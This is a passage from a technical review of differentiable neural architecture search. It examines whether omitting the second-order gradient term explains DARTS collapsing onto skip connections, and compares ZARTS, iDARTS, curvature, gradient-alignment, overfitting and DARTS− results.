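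The result for T = 1 and K = 1 is puzzling because this setting recovers no more of the correction than second-order DARTS does at the start of a standard search, yet its accuracy is 35 points higher. One extra term can hardly explain that gap. The learning rates could, because Zhang and colleagues found that iDARTS is sensitive to the rates for both w and α and does better when they are small. Their DARTS figures exactly match Dong and Yang's, so they may come from the benchmark paper, which used different settings. Better settings also improved plain DARTS in *NATS-Bench*.

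With T = 4, raising K from 0 to 2 added about three points on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet-16-120. This is modest evidence in favour of a larger second-order term. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the inverse Hessian, because at γ = 0.01 the three-term sum is close to the one-step estimate multiplied by three, except where the loss curves steeply.

At K = 3, accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 and rose on ImageNet-16-120. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shorter series adds noise to the gradient, which helps the search explore. Ordinary variation between searches is at least as likely an explanation, because the fourth term changes the estimate so little.

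iDARTS was also run on the largest space of NAS-Bench-1Shot1, which has no skip connections. Searches with T = 5 generally beat those with T = 1, and extra terms then helped the search reach good architectures sooner, up to about K = 2. So estimating the trained weights more fully can improve a search even when it can't collapse onto skip connections.

On NAS-Bench-201, iDARTS reached a final accuracy of 93.58%, about the same as the 93.70% that random search averaged. In the original DARTS space, the best iDARTS cell had an error of 2.37 ± 0.03%, compared with 2.76 ± 0.09% for the published second-order DARTS cell. That is a good result, but those searches followed the standard DARTS settings, under which DARTS itself usually finds a reasonable cell. Zhang and colleagues don't report a 200-epoch search in that space, the setting in which collapse occurs most reliably.

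### Measuring the response by retraining

ZARTS estimates the response by changing α slightly, retraining the weights and comparing validation losses. Wang and colleagues tried three rules for turning these losses into an update of α. The default, maximum-likelihood guided parameter search, works like this:

1. Draw four random changes to α, called u₁ to u₄.
2. For each change, set the architecture parameters to α + uᵢ and train the weights for M = 10 steps on training images.
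3. Measure the validation loss L(α + uᵢ) with the retrained weights.
4. Give each change the score below, divide each score by the sum of all four, and move α by the weighted average of the changes.

$$c_i=\frac{\exp\big(-[L(\alpha+u_i)-L(\alpha)]/\tau\big)}{q(u_i)}$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly the update favours the best change. Dividing by q(uᵢ), the probability density of drawing uᵢ, stops a change from counting more just because it was likely to be drawn.

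Suppose there is a single architecture parameter, the densities are equal and τ = 0.01. If changes of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 alter the validation loss by −0.02, −0.01, 0 and +0.01, the scores are proportional to 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. The weights are therefore 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the parameter rises by about 0.14.

Wang and colleagues prove that this average points along the negative gradient when the changes are small and the loss is smooth. The rule reduces to first-order DARTS if the weights are fixed and to second-order DARTS if they are trained for one step. Ten training steps capture much more of the response. On a quadratic loss, with the usual learning rate of 0.025 and momentum of 0.9 (momentum carries part of each step into the next), ten steps cover about 83% of the distance to the new minimum at curvature 1 and about 10% at curvature 0.1. ZARTS is therefore a much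 stronger test of the missing response than iDARTS, whose best setting recovers 3% at curvature 1.

Wang and colleagues left the zero operation out of the original space, so α has 196 entries. A random direction in 196 dimensions is typically about 86° away from any given direction, so four random changes would give a very noisy estimate. According to the supplementary materials for *ZARTS*, the default rule draws some of its changes around the negative first-order gradient, so it still gets part of its direction from the gradient it is meant to replace. The other two rules don't use that gradient. One compares the losses at α + u and α − u, and the other tries changes of several sizes and keeps the best, or leaves α unchanged if none of them helps. Both rules also avoid the collapse, so the first-order gradient isn't necessary for avoiding it.

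### Maps of the validation loss

To see how fixed weights affect the search, Wang and colleagues trained a supernet for 50 epochs and chose two random perpendicular directions in the space of α. They moved α along both directions, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.02, and recorded the validation loss at each point. They did this three times, treating the weights differently each time.

With the weights fixed, as in first-order DARTS, the surface was sharp. Retraining the weights for ten steps at every point made the surface flatter and moved its minimum. With one step, the surface was only slightly flatter than with fixed weights, and its minimum was also in the wrong place. This agrees with the calculation that one step recovers very little of the response.

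Wang and colleagues conclude that the approximation in DARTS distorts the loss and makes the search unstable. The maps support only part of this, because a flatter map after retraining isn't evidence that the first-order gradient was wrong at the current α. Suppose that the training and validation losses were the same function, which makes g2 zero, and that the weights at the centre of the map were fully trained. Further training couldn't change the loss at the centre and could only lower it elsewhere. The retrained surface would be flatter than the fixed one, but both would have the same slope at the centre, which is the only slope a DARTS step uses.

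The shifted minimum has a similar weakness. It shows that fixed weights give misleading losses for values of α some distance away, but DARTS takes small steps and trains the weights after each one. A plot of ten updates gives more direct evidence, since all three ZARTS rules moved towards the minimum and DARTS missed it. But the updates start from only one random point, and two directions out of 196 show only a small part of the surface.

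### Long searches and the spaces where DARTS fails

The 200-epoch runs are more convincing. Wang and colleagues ran DARTS and ZARTS in the original search space, extracted an architecture every 25 epochs and retrained each one for 600 epochs. The ZARTS architectures stayed at about 97.4% accuracy and 4.0 million parameters. The accuracy of the DARTS architectures gradually fell, and their parameter counts dropped quickly after epoch 50.

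ZARTS also seems to converge. Its cells changed during the first 100 epochs, then stabilized, and kept the same connections after epoch 150. In the same test, operations without trainable weights gradually became dominant in PC-DARTS and in both versions of SDARTS, a variant that perturbs α during the search to smooth the validation loss. Randomly perturbing α therefore does not by itself explain why ZARTS avoids this problem.

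The next table gives CIFAR-10 test errors in the four reduced spaces. Each figure is the best of four searches, and the ZARTS column covers all three update rules.

| Search space | DARTS | ZARTS |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 3.84% | 2.50% to 2.83% |
| S2 | 4.85% | 3.08% to 3.35% |
| S3 | 3.34% | 2.56% to 2.59% |
| S4 | 7.20% | 3.52% to 4.90% |

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Across the three datasets, ZARTS beat DARTS in 35 of 36 comparisons. The gain on S4 can't come from avoiding skip connections, because that space has none.

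ZARTS can still fail, however. The supplementary materials also give averages over four searches, with larger final networks. On S4, the default rule averaged 2.99 ± 0.21% error, but the other two averaged 3.35 ± 0.93% and 4.11 ± 1.07%, so some of their searches went badly. Regularised versions of DARTS also did about as well as ZARTS on these spaces, with a best error of 3.56% on S4, so good results there don't require a better estimate of the response.

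### What else changes along with the estimate

If ZARTS works because it captures how the weights respond, more retraining should improve its results. Wang and colleagues varied M in the original space, running three searches for each value. The average error was 2.62 ± 0.15% at M = 2 and 2.54 ± 0.07% at M = 10, a difference well within the spread. The parameter count rose steadily from 2.91 to 3.71 million, which suggests that more retraining does favour operations with trainable weights.

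But M = 2 already gave nearly all of the advantage over DARTS. Wang and colleagues report an average error of 3.38 ± 0.23% for first-order DARTS. Two retraining steps recover only about 7% of the response at curvature 1, so either a small share of the response is enough, or most of the advantage comes from something else in the method.

One candidate is how often α changes. At M = 2, ZARTS needs at least eight training steps for each update of α, yet its whole search takes 0.3 GPU-days, less than the 0.4 listed for first-order DARTS, so it must update α much less often. At M = 10, each update needs at least 40 training steps and a search takes 1.0 GPU-days. If a step takes about as long in both methods, ZARTS makes roughly one eighth as many updates as DARTS over the same number of epochs. Its 200-epoch search would then contain about half as many updates as a standard 50-epoch DARTS search.

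This weakens the comparison of long runs but doesn't overturn it, because a single ZARTS update could be larger than a DARTS update, and cells that keep the same connections for the last 50 epochs don't look like they are about to collapse. A similar doubt applies to iDARTS. With T = 4, either the weights get four times as much training or α gets a quarter as many updates, and either change might delay a collapse. Total computation is less of a concern for ZARTS, because it and second-order DARTS are both listed at 1.0 GPU-days.

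Two of the variants that Wang and colleagues built keep more of the search the same. MergeNAS makes all the convolutions on an edge share one set of weights. Its error was 2.73% with the first-order gradient and 2.68% with the one-step estimate. When they replaced the gradient with ZARTS updates, the average error over four searches was 2.36 ± 0.18%. We would expect this order if the weights' response to the architecture matters, but switching to ZARTS also introduces sampling and less frequent updates.

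P-ZARTS applies the same idea to P-DARTS, which normally fixes the number of skip connections in a normal cell at two. Without that rule, the error of P-DARTS rises from 2.50% to 3.52%, while the error of P-ZARTS rises from an average of 2.41% to 2.80%. A fuller estimate of the trained weights thus removes much, but not all, of the need to limit skip connections.

A simple experiment could isolate the effect of the weights' response to α by retraining the weights for ten steps, as ZARTS does, and then updating α with the direct term alone, on the same schedule and with a similar amount of noise. If that search collapsed and ZARTS didn't, the missing response would be the likely cause. Neither *iDARTS* nor *ZARTS* includes this control.

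### A linear program in place of the inverse

Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *LP-NAS*, look for changes to α and w together. If d_α and d_w are those changes, they solve

$$\min_{d_\alpha,\,d_w}\; \nabla_\alpha L_{val}\cdot d_\alpha+\nabla_w L_{val}\cdot d_w\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big(\nabla^2_{\alpha,w}L_{train}\big)^{\!\top} d_\alpha+H\,d_w=0$$

with every entry of d_α between −1 and 1. (The symbol ⊤ swaps the rows and columns of the matrix.) This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves well. The constraint is the balance equation behind g2. If H has an inverse, solving the constraint for d_w turns the objective into (g1 + g2) · d_α, so the program finds a descent direction for the exact gradient without inverting H.

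The full program is far too large to solve for a supernet. In the version with randomly selected weights, each update accounts for the response of only one group of at most 1,025 weights, about 0.05% of the total, and it approximates the Hessian even for those. Another version picks the group with the largest training gradient relative to its size. The two did about equally well, so which weights are included seems to matter little.

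Over three searches on CIFAR-10, the supernet's reported validation accuracy averaged 84.9% with the linear program and 81.9% with DARTS. After about 12 hours of retraining, the networks chosen with the linear program reached 89% to 90% test accuracy, compared with 70.8% for DARTS.

Those figures come from runs on a single processor core with a time limit. Fully trained DARTS networks normally reach about 97%, so 70.8% reflects interrupted training more than a bad design. The DARTS networks had 3.4 million parameters and the others 1.4 to 1.7 million, and a smaller network completes more of its training in a fixed time. The smaller networks may also have come from collapsed searches, because the collapsed networks of Bi and colleagues had 1.4 to 1.5 million parameters, although those were slightly wider.

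The higher supernet accuracy also has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve the response. Shukla and colleagues updated α only twice per epoch, so the search spent almost all its time training weights, whereas DARTS spends at least half of its passes on α. Each update moved a parameter by at most 0.00275, so even after 50 epochs, an operation that began with an equal share of its edge would have less than 20% of the mixture. *LP-NAS* shows that a search can use fuller second-order information with modest overhead, but it doesn't test whether that information prevents collapse.

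### What current searches use

*Designing Compact Neural Architectures via Neuron Gating and Mixed Activation* (August 2026) is by the same three researchers as *LP-NAS*. Its search method gives each neuron an adjustable gate and a mixture of activation functions, updates both with the one-step gradient estimate, and then removes the neurons whose gates are nearly closed.

*Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models*, from June 2026, uses the one-step estimate to choose among four operators for combining learned prompts with image data in each layer. For stability, it relies on a separate term in the outer objective rather than on the estimate. This term rewards an even mixture of the operators, to stop one from taking over too early. A gradually falling temperature then makes the mixture favor one operator more strongly.

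Some searches leave out the inner problem altogether. *DASH* (2026) decides which layers of a model should use full attention and which a less computationally demanding linear form. It freezes all the weights during the search, trains only the architecture parameters, and adapts the weights afterwards. In pilot runs, training the weights during the search as well gave no consistent improvement and made the optimisation more complex.

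## Measurements of why the search ends in skip connections

An error in the architecture gradient could push α towards any operation, yet long searches in the original DARTS space keep ending in skip connections. Several research groups have looked for a reason inside the supernet, measuring how sharply the validation loss curves, how the gradients from different cells combine, how quickly different architectures train, and how badly the operations overfit. Each of these could cause the collapse by itself, or it could determine which operations an inaccurate gradient pushes α towards.

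### Curvature of the validation loss

A network whose weights settle in a sharp minimum of the loss during ordinary training often generalises worse than one in a flat minimum. Zela and colleagues asked whether the same is true of α. They computed the architecture Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to α, on a random batch of images. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Every five epochs they also retrained the architecture the search would have chosen at that point.

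In S1 to S4, the eigenvalue rose as the chosen architectures got worse, while the supernet's validation error kept improving. Across 24 architectures from S1, the correlation between the eigenvalue and test error was 0.867. Some came from standard DARTS and others from searches with extra regularisation, so the correlation could partly reflect regularisation lowering both.

As a check, the next table averages the three searches that the paper's appendix lists for each of four dropout rates in every space. Each entry gives the CIFAR-10 test error, then the largest eigenvalue at the end of the search.

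| Search space | No dropout | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 4.66%, 0.85 | 3.58%, 0.21 | 3.29%, 0.18 | 3.07%, 0.27 |
| S2 | 4.42%, 0.45 | 4.44%, 0.21 | 3.57%, 0.33 | 3.61%, 0.29 |
| S3 | 4.12%, 0.49 | 3.21%, 0.19 | 3.20%, 0.24 | 4.03%, 0.26 |
| S4 | 6.95%, 0.39 | 3.98%, 0.07 | 3.77%, 0.06 | 3.53%, 0.06 |

In S2, the lowest dropout rate halved the eigenvalue but left the error unchanged. At the next rate, the eigenvalue rose again, yet the error fell by almost a percentage point. Over the 12 individual searches in each space, the correlation between eigenvalue and error is about 0.97 in S4 and 0.70 in S1, but only 0.42 in S3 and 0.37 in S2. The eigenvalue therefore predicts error best in S4, which has no skip connections, and worst in the two spaces where a convolution competes with a skip connection on every edge. An eigenvalue from a single batch is noisy,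 which would weaken all these correlations.

Zela and colleagues suggest that high curvature is harmful because it should make the loss rise more when discretisation replaces each mixture of operations with the single chosen one. They measured the supernet's accuracy before and after discretisation, without retraining the weights, and never found a large drop when curvature was low. The explanation is plausible but rough, because curvature only describes the loss close to the current α, whereas giving one operation all the weight on an edge would require an infinitely large difference between its α and the others.

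They also built a search space of only 81 architectures and trained all of them in advance. DARTS came close to the best architecture, then moved away from it at around epoch 40, while the supernet's validation error levelled off.

### Remedies based on curvature

The simplest remedy from Zela and colleagues is to stop the search when the eigenvalue rises too fast. They average the eigenvalue over five epochs and compare this average with the one from five epochs earlier. If the earlier average is less than 75% of the current one, they stop and return the earlier architecture. For example, a rise from 0.20 to 0.27 would trigger the rule.

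Early stopping lowered the average error on CIFAR-10 from 4.66% to 3.05% in S1, from 4.42% to 3.41% in S2, from 4.12% to 3.71% in S3 and from 6.95% to 4.17% in S4. It also helped in all four spaces on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Any rule that stops the search before the architectures deteriorate should help, so these results don't establish that curvature causes the deterioration.

Their other remedy is to regularise the network weights more strongly during the search. Besides dropout, they tried weight decay at up to 81 times the usual strength. They then ran four searches with different strengths and kept the architecture that did best in a short validation run. With weight decay, this procedure gave errors of 2.78%, 3.31%, 2.51% and 3.56% in S1 to S4, 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points lower than standard DARTS.

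In the original space, the same procedure made no difference on CIFAR-10 (2.95% against 2.91%). On CIFAR-100 it lowered the error from 20.58% to 18.01%. Regularisation also helped on disparity estimation, which works out depth from two camera images. The strongest data augmentation raised the supernet's own error from 4.49 to 7.45 but lowered the final network's error from 3.83 to 2.33. A supernet that fits its data less well can therefore lead to a better architecture.

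Zela and colleagues ran second-order DARTS throughout, so stronger regularisation prevented the collapse without a better estimate of the second-order term. But the regularisation may have worked by shrinking the part of the term that the estimate misses. The strongest weight decay raises the curvature of an otherwise flat direction from 0.0003 to about 0.024, which makes the weights' response in that direction 81 times smaller. The one-step estimate would still recover only about 0.06% of this response, but the part it misses would be much smaller.

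The curvature measurements don't rule out dropping the second-order term as a cause of collapse either, because the architecture Hessian, like the direct term, is computed with the weights fixed. The maps of the validation loss in *ZARTS* became flatter after ten steps of retraining, so some of the measured sharpness may come from weights that haven't adapted to a new α. A search can also fail without this curvature. In the two-variable example from the DARTS paper, the validation loss is linear in α when the weight is fixed, and first-order DARTS still stops at the wrong point.

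Designers of search methods still aim for flatness. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (2025) adds a search for flat regions to existing variants of DARTS and generally improves them. Curvature can explain why a mixture loses accuracy when the search discretises it, but not why skip connections have the largest share of that mixture.

### Conflicting gradients from cells that share α

All normal cells in the supernet share one α but have their own weights, so the gradient for α is a sum of contributions from different depths. *Λ-DARTS* (Movahedi, Adabinejad and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely these contributions align. Its measure, the layer alignment Λ, is the cosine of the angle between two cells' gradients with respect to the mixing weights, averaged over all pairs of cells. A value of 1 means every cell's gradient points the same way, and 0 means the gradients are perpendicular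 on average. In ordinary DARTS, Λ stayed close to 0.

They argue that low alignment prevents α from settling normally. If u_ℓ is the gradient from cell ℓ with respect to the mixing weights, the gradient with respect to α is

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{val}=J\sum_{\ell}u_\ell$$

where J contains the derivatives of the softmax. The search can come to rest only if the sum or J approaches zero. Perpendicular gradients can't cancel one another, so the sum stays above zero unless every cell's gradient vanishes. That leaves J, which approaches zero when one operation takes nearly the whole edge. With two operations, for instance, the derivative of a mixing weight p with respect to its own α is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. This state is called saturation, and it can stop the search even if the chosen operation is a poor one.

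Movahedi and colleagues compared gradients from the first five cells with those from the last five on NAS-Bench-201, averaging over four searches. Gradients from the first cells, near the input, mostly favoured convolutions, while those from the last cells, near the output, mostly favoured skip connections. The last cells also had larger gradients, because gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through a network. The last cells therefore dominate the shared α, which gives every cell the skip connections that suit the last ones.

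Liang and colleagues found the same split when they let cells at different depths have different designs in a search on CIFAR-100. The first cells ended up with mostly convolutions, and the last cells had many skip connections. This also happened in the 20-cell search by Bi and colleagues, in which every cell had its own α. Sharing α can therefore spread skip connections through the network, but it isn't why the search selects them in the later cells. The amended second-order term improved the architecture in that 20-cell search, which suggests that an inaccurate gradient contributes to the excess of skip connections in those cells.

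The argument about convergence has a gap as well. Suppose six cells have gradients of equal length. Their sum is 2.4 times as long as one of them when the alignment Λ is 0, and 5.2 times as long when Λ is 0.7. The sum is zero only when Λ is −0.2. Raising the alignment above zero therefore makes it harder for the gradients to cancel. Higher alignment could still help because, if similar operations suit all the cells, there may be an α at which every cell's gradient is small.

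### Whether the missing term causes the low alignment

To test whether an inaccurate architecture gradient causes the low alignment, Movahedi and colleagues added a second-order term to each cell's gradient and measured Λ again on NAS-Bench-201. Λ varied between 0.06 and 0.08 both with and without the term. In their own method, accuracy didn't improve much until Λ passed 0.2. They conclude that the gradient approximation doesn't cause the low alignment.

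This conclusion is too strong because the test used the one-step estimate rather than the exact term. The estimate recovers so little of the true correction that we would expect it to barely change the alignment, even if the exact term would raise it. The test also measured gradients in existing searches, so it doesn't show where a search with a more accurate gradient would have gone.

Movahedi and colleagues explain the low alignment between cells' gradients with a theory of residual networks, in which each layer makes a small correction to a running estimate of the best features. Good corrections don't undo earlier ones, so the outputs of convolutions at different depths should be nearly perpendicular. A cell's gradient for an operation is the product of that operation's output and the gradient that arrives at the next node. They found that the arriving gradients were similar across cells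 but the convolution outputs were not, which accounts for the low alignment without involving the second-order term.

Λ-DARTS raises the alignment by subtracting a multiple of Λ from the training loss, which requires two extra forward and backward passes per step. It otherwise uses the first-order gradient. On NAS-Bench-201, all four of its searches found the same architecture, with 94.36% test accuracy, 0.01 points below the best in the benchmark. After 200 epochs in the original space, its cell had five operations with trainable weights and reached 97.34% accuracy, about the same as Amended-DARTS.

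A search can therefore avoid collapse without a better estimate of the second-order term. However, the added term acts on the network weights and could help by regularising them. Movahedi and colleagues reported an average accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 of 94.0% when they applied the term to the weights, but 91.4% when they applied it to α. The results in S4 also fit poorly with an explanation based on skip connections, because Λ-DARTS lowered the best error there from 7.20% to 2.46% even though that space has no skip connections.

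### Training speed

Skip connections help gradients reach the early layers of a network, so an architecture with many of them may train faster. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, proved a version of this for a simplified supernet in which α stays fixed while gradient descent trains the weights. With step size η, each step multiplies the training loss by at most 1 − ηλ/4, where

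$$\lambda\;\propto\;\sum_{s=0}^{h-2}\big(p^{\,\text{conv}}_{s\to h-1}\big)^2\prod_{t=0}^{s-1}\big(p^{\,\text{skip}}_{t\to s}\big)^2$$

Here the cell has nodes 0 to h − 1, and p is an operation's share of the edge between two nodes. A larger λ guarantees faster training. λ depends on the skip connection's share of all the edges before the last node, but on the convolution's share of only the edges into the last node.

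If the skip connection has a share a of every early edge in a four-node cell, and the convolution has a share c of every edge into the last node, the sum is c²(1 + a² + a⁴). Raising a from one third to 0.8 makes the sum 1.8 times larger, so skip connections increase the guaranteed speed. But raising c by the same amount makes the sum 5.8 times larger, and with no convolution on the last edges, the sum is zero. The guaranteed speed is therefore higher for a mixture of skip connections and convolutions than for the fully collapsed cell that Bi and colleagues found, in which every edge is a skip connection.

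The proof also assumes conditions that DARTS doesn't meet. It covers full-batch gradient descent on a squared loss, with a smooth activation function and no pooling. The number of channels must exceed a quantity that grows with the square of the number of training images. For 25,000 images that square is 625 million, whereas the DARTS supernet starts with 16 channels. The guaranteed training rate is only a minimum, and a network can train much faster.

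Zhou and colleagues supported the theorem with an experiment. They built networks of eight cells from 3×3 convolutions, replaced none, 37.5% or 62.5% of the operations with skip connections, and trained them on CIFAR-10. The networks with more skip connections converged faster. This is good evidence that skip connections speed up training, but it doesn't show that DARTS selects architectures because they train faster.

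Zhou and colleagues argue that whatever lowers the training loss faster should also lower the validation loss faster, because training and validation images come from the same distribution. The two expected losses are equal when the weights don't depend on the images, but they differ once the weights have adapted to the training images, and the gap is large by the end of a search.

It is also unclear how first-order DARTS could reward speed. It compares mixtures at fixed weights, so its gradient doesn't measure how quickly a mixture would improve with training. Second-order DARTS does measure this over one step, because its extra term pushes α towards mixtures for which the next training step would lower the validation loss more. If a reward for speed caused the collapse, second-order DARTS should collapse at least as soon as first-order DARTS, but Dong and Yang observed the opposite on NAS-Bench-201.

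A more plausible mechanism is that skip connections have a head start. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) points out that a skip connection needs no training, so its output is consistent from the first epoch, while the convolutions start from random filters. This difference can affect the direct term even at fixed weights. The paper also derives, for a simplified model of one edge, that the skip connection's optimal share grows with the errors in the other operations' outputs, and untrained filters would make those errors large early in the search.

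In this account, undertrained weights cause the collapse, which would fit the large improvement iDARTS showed when the weights were trained longer between updates of α. But the head start this gives skip connections can't be the whole explanation, because they keep gaining long after the filters have become useful.

### Overfitting of the operations

Overfitting, by contrast, gets worse as the search goes on. Liang and colleagues found that the supernet's training accuracy can reach 99%, while its validation accuracy is 88% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. The larger gap on CIFAR-100 could explain why skip connections accumulated there in about half as many epochs as on CIFAR-10.

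They argue that the features from the first cells still work fairly well on validation images, but the later cells have overfit the training images. A skip connection in a later cell passes the earlier features through unchanged. Since DARTS updates α on validation images, it shifts weight to the skip connections in those cells. This would explain the split between early and late cells even if the gradient had no error.

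In *Operation-Level Early Stopping for Robustifying Differentiable NAS*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a single edge. They trained the α on that edge, kept all the others at zero, and recorded the validation loss with each operation's output. Over about 40,000 steps, twice the length of a standard search, the convolutions' validation losses rose and their α fell.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with a separate sigmoid for each operation instead of the softmax, so that one operation could gain weight without taking it from another. The α still fell as the validation loss rose, so the weight on convolutions can fall without direct competition between operations. When they compared only operations without trainable weights, the skip connection got the highest α. They attribute this to the skip connection keeping more of its input's information than pooling or the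 zero operation.

Overfitting can thus explain why the search moves away from convolutions, and the information each remaining operation keeps can explain which one replaces them. Results from the S4 search space support this two-part explanation. DARTS chose a noise operation over convolutions on most edges there, even though noise doesn't help gradients flow or speed up training. Noise has no weights, so it can't overfit, and it is the only alternative to convolutions in that space.

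Subbotko also found that the replacement can be pooling rather than a skip connection. Over 100 epochs, plain DARTS again ended with many skip connections. MIDAS, which calculates the architecture parameters separately for each input, stayed stable, but with weaker regularisation it chose more pooling.

Some descriptions of the problem are less clear about cause and effect. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* says that the supernet tends to overfit by relying heavily on skip connections. Liang and colleagues argue that overfitting comes first and leads the search to favor skip connections. The single-edge test supports this order, because the convolutions' losses rose while α on every other edge stayed fixed.

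### The link between overfitting and the second-order term

Overfitting also makes the second-order term larger, because the term has the validation gradient ∇w L_val as a factor. This gradient grows as the weights that best fit the training images move further from those that best fit the validation images.

Jiang and colleagues calculated the cosine of the angle between each convolution's training gradient and its validation gradient, and found that it gradually fell during the search. Overfitting would cause this fall, but the cosine would also fall without overfitting, because a batch's gradient is mostly noise near a minimum of the training loss. The cosine also doesn't measure the length of the validation gradient, which determines the size of the second-order term.

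A small calculation shows how overfitting and a missing response could together push the search away from convolutions. Suppose that a convolution has a share p of an edge and a single weight w, and that the edge's other operations contribute nothing to the prediction pw. The best prediction is 1 for the training images and 0.8 for the validation images:

$$L_{train}=\tfrac12(pw-1)^2,\qquad L_{val}=\tfrac12(pw-0.8)^2$$

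Training sets w to 1/p, so the prediction is always 1 and the validation loss is always 0.02, whatever the convolution's share p. The exact gradient with respect to p is therefore zero. First-order DARTS uses only the direct term, which is 0.2/p. The prediction is too large, and at fixed weights a smaller share would reduce it, so the search lowers p. Training then increases w until the prediction is 1 again, and the search lowers p further. Including the second-order term, −0.2/p, would cancel the direct term exactly.

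The one-step estimate recovers only a fraction ξp² of the correction, because the training loss has curvature p² with respect to w. With ξ = 0.025, it recovers 0.6% at p = 0.5 and 0.025% at p = 0.1, so the estimate gets worse as the convolution's share p shrinks.

This bias has a definite direction as long as overfitted operations make overconfident predictions, as classifiers commonly do on new images. If the best prediction were larger for the validation images than for the training images, the direct term would raise p instead. A skip connection has no weight that can grow back, so it doesn't take part in the cycle.

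Liang and colleagues explain the collapse with a mathematical example that has the same structure. In their model, a share α₀ of each input skips a trainable layer, and a classifier separates two classes. They show that the validation gradient raises α₀ once the classifier's weights are large enough. But each input gets the same predicted class whether it passes through the fitted layer or skips it. The gradient raises α₀ only because skipping the layer makes the model slightly less confident, by about 2% if the training points in each class have a spread of 0.3.

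The proof fixes the length of the classifier's weights, so the fitted weights don't depend on α₀. The second-order term is therefore zero, and overfitting alone leads to the skip connection. If training also sets the length, the weights grow to make up for any loss of confidence. Changing α₀ then has no effect on the validation loss after retraining, and a correct second-order term would stop the drift toward the skip connection.

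Real supernets differ from both examples. Batch normalisation fixes the scale of a convolution's output, so the convolution can't restore its contribution just by increasing its filter weights, although later layers can adapt. Overfitting may also cause skip connections to give a lower validation loss even after the weights have adjusted. An exact gradient would then favour them too, and the problem would be using a supernet trained on 25,000 images to choose an architecture for longer, more strongly regularised training.

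Jiang and colleagues use only the first-order gradient and stop training a convolution once the average cosine over 20 steps falls below a threshold, which is 0.3 for CIFAR-10 in the original space. The number of skip connections then stayed stable through 200 epochs, and the architectures found by three searches of standard length had an average error of 2.41 ± 0.11%. This remedy is compatible with both accounts. Freezing a convolution limits its overfitting, and it also removes the convolution's response to α, so the first-order gradient omits nothing for those weights for the rest of the search.

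Using the same images for α and w should also remove the bias, because the direct term in the calculation above would then be zero at trained weights. *Single-level Optimization For Differential Architecture Search* (2020) proposes this, arguing that training α and w on different data biases the gradient towards operations without weights. However, the paper reports that these operations dominate from the start of the search, before the supernet has had time to overfit. The fact that they need no training would explain this early lead better than overfitting would.

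## Experiments that stop the collapse without the second-order term

Several groups have kept the first-order gradient and changed another part of the search, such as how the operations compete, how the search picks the final ones, or which images it uses to fit α. Many of their searches avoid collapse, as do searches with stronger regularisation, early stopping or matched training settings. If leaving out the second-order term were enough to cause collapse, every search that follows the first-order gradient for long enough should collapse.

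If a search stays stable without g2, omitting the term isn't sufficient to cause collapse. The omission could still do harm, because a fix may work by making g2 smaller or by slowing the search so that it ends before the errors build up.

### An extra skip connection that fades away

A skip connection in the supernet is a candidate for the final architecture, but it also makes the whole network easier to train. *DARTS−* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that this second effect inflates the skip connection's architecture parameter. The paper illustrates this with a 50-layer residual network that has a trainable coefficient on its skip connections. Whether the coefficient started at 0, 0.5 or 1, it settled near 1 after about 40 epochs.

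Their remedy is to add a separate skip connection to every edge, with a strength β that α doesn't control. If p_o is the softmax share of operation *o*, the edge outputs

$$\bar{o}(x)=\beta x+\sum_{o}p_o\,o(x)$$

During a standard search, β decreases linearly from 1 to 0, so the supernet ends as an ordinary DARTS supernet. The search updates α with only the direct term and takes 0.4 GPU-days, the same as first-order DARTS.

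Repeated searches in the original space gave an average error of about 2.6%. The most informative test used S3 and varied the starting value of β, with three searches for each value.

| Starting value of β | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|
| 0 (first-order DARTS) | 4.58 ± 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.11 ± 0.16% |
| 0.4 | 3.04 ± 0.19% |
| 0.7 | 2.76 ± 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.65 ± 0.04% |

The error falls steadily as β rises, even though g2 is missing at every value of β. The large spread at β = 0 makes the size of the first drop uncertain.

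*DARTS−* explains the improvement with the training-speed theorem of Zhou and colleagues. When β is much larger than the skip connection's own share, raising that share hardly speeds up training. This explanation fits β = 1 but not β = 0.1, which is below the one-third share that each operation in S3 starts with. It also can't explain the improvement in S4, which has no skip connections. The average error there was 2.91% with the extra path, compared with 6.95% for standard DARTS.

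The extra path may also reduce the error from leaving out g2. In the earlier calculation, an overfitted convolution with share p predicted 1 where 0.8 was best for the validation images, and the first-order gradient wrongly lowered p at a rate of 0.2/p. Suppose a fixed path supplies b of the prediction. Training then brings the convolution's contribution to 1 − b, and the first-order gradient lowers p at a rate of 0.2(1 − b)/p. The exact gradient is still zero, so this rate is entirely error, and with b = 0.8 it is a fifth of its former size. DARTS− could therefore work partly by making the missing term less important.

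The same experiments suggest that high curvature alone is not enough to cause collapse. The largest eigenvalue of the architecture Hessian kept rising in most DARTS− searches, but the architectures stayed good. In one search in the original space, the accuracy of the five sampled architectures after retraining rose from 96.5% to 97.4%, and the best one came from the point with the highest eigenvalue. A rule that stops the search when curvature rises could have missed it.

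### Operations that no longer compete

Chu and colleagues blame the collapse on both the softmax and the skip connection. A skip connection and a convolution work well together in the supernet, but under the softmax one can gain weight only at the expense of the others, and discretisation then removes the one with less weight. Their method, Fair DARTS, uses the first-order gradient and replaces the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each operation, which turns the operation's α into a weight between 0 and 1. An extra loss term pushes these weights towards 0 or 1. The search keeps operations with weights above 0.85, on at most two edges per node.

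They also ran several controls in the original space without the zero operation. The table gives average errors on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Architectures | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, skip connections removed from the space | 7 | 3.12 ± 0.18% |
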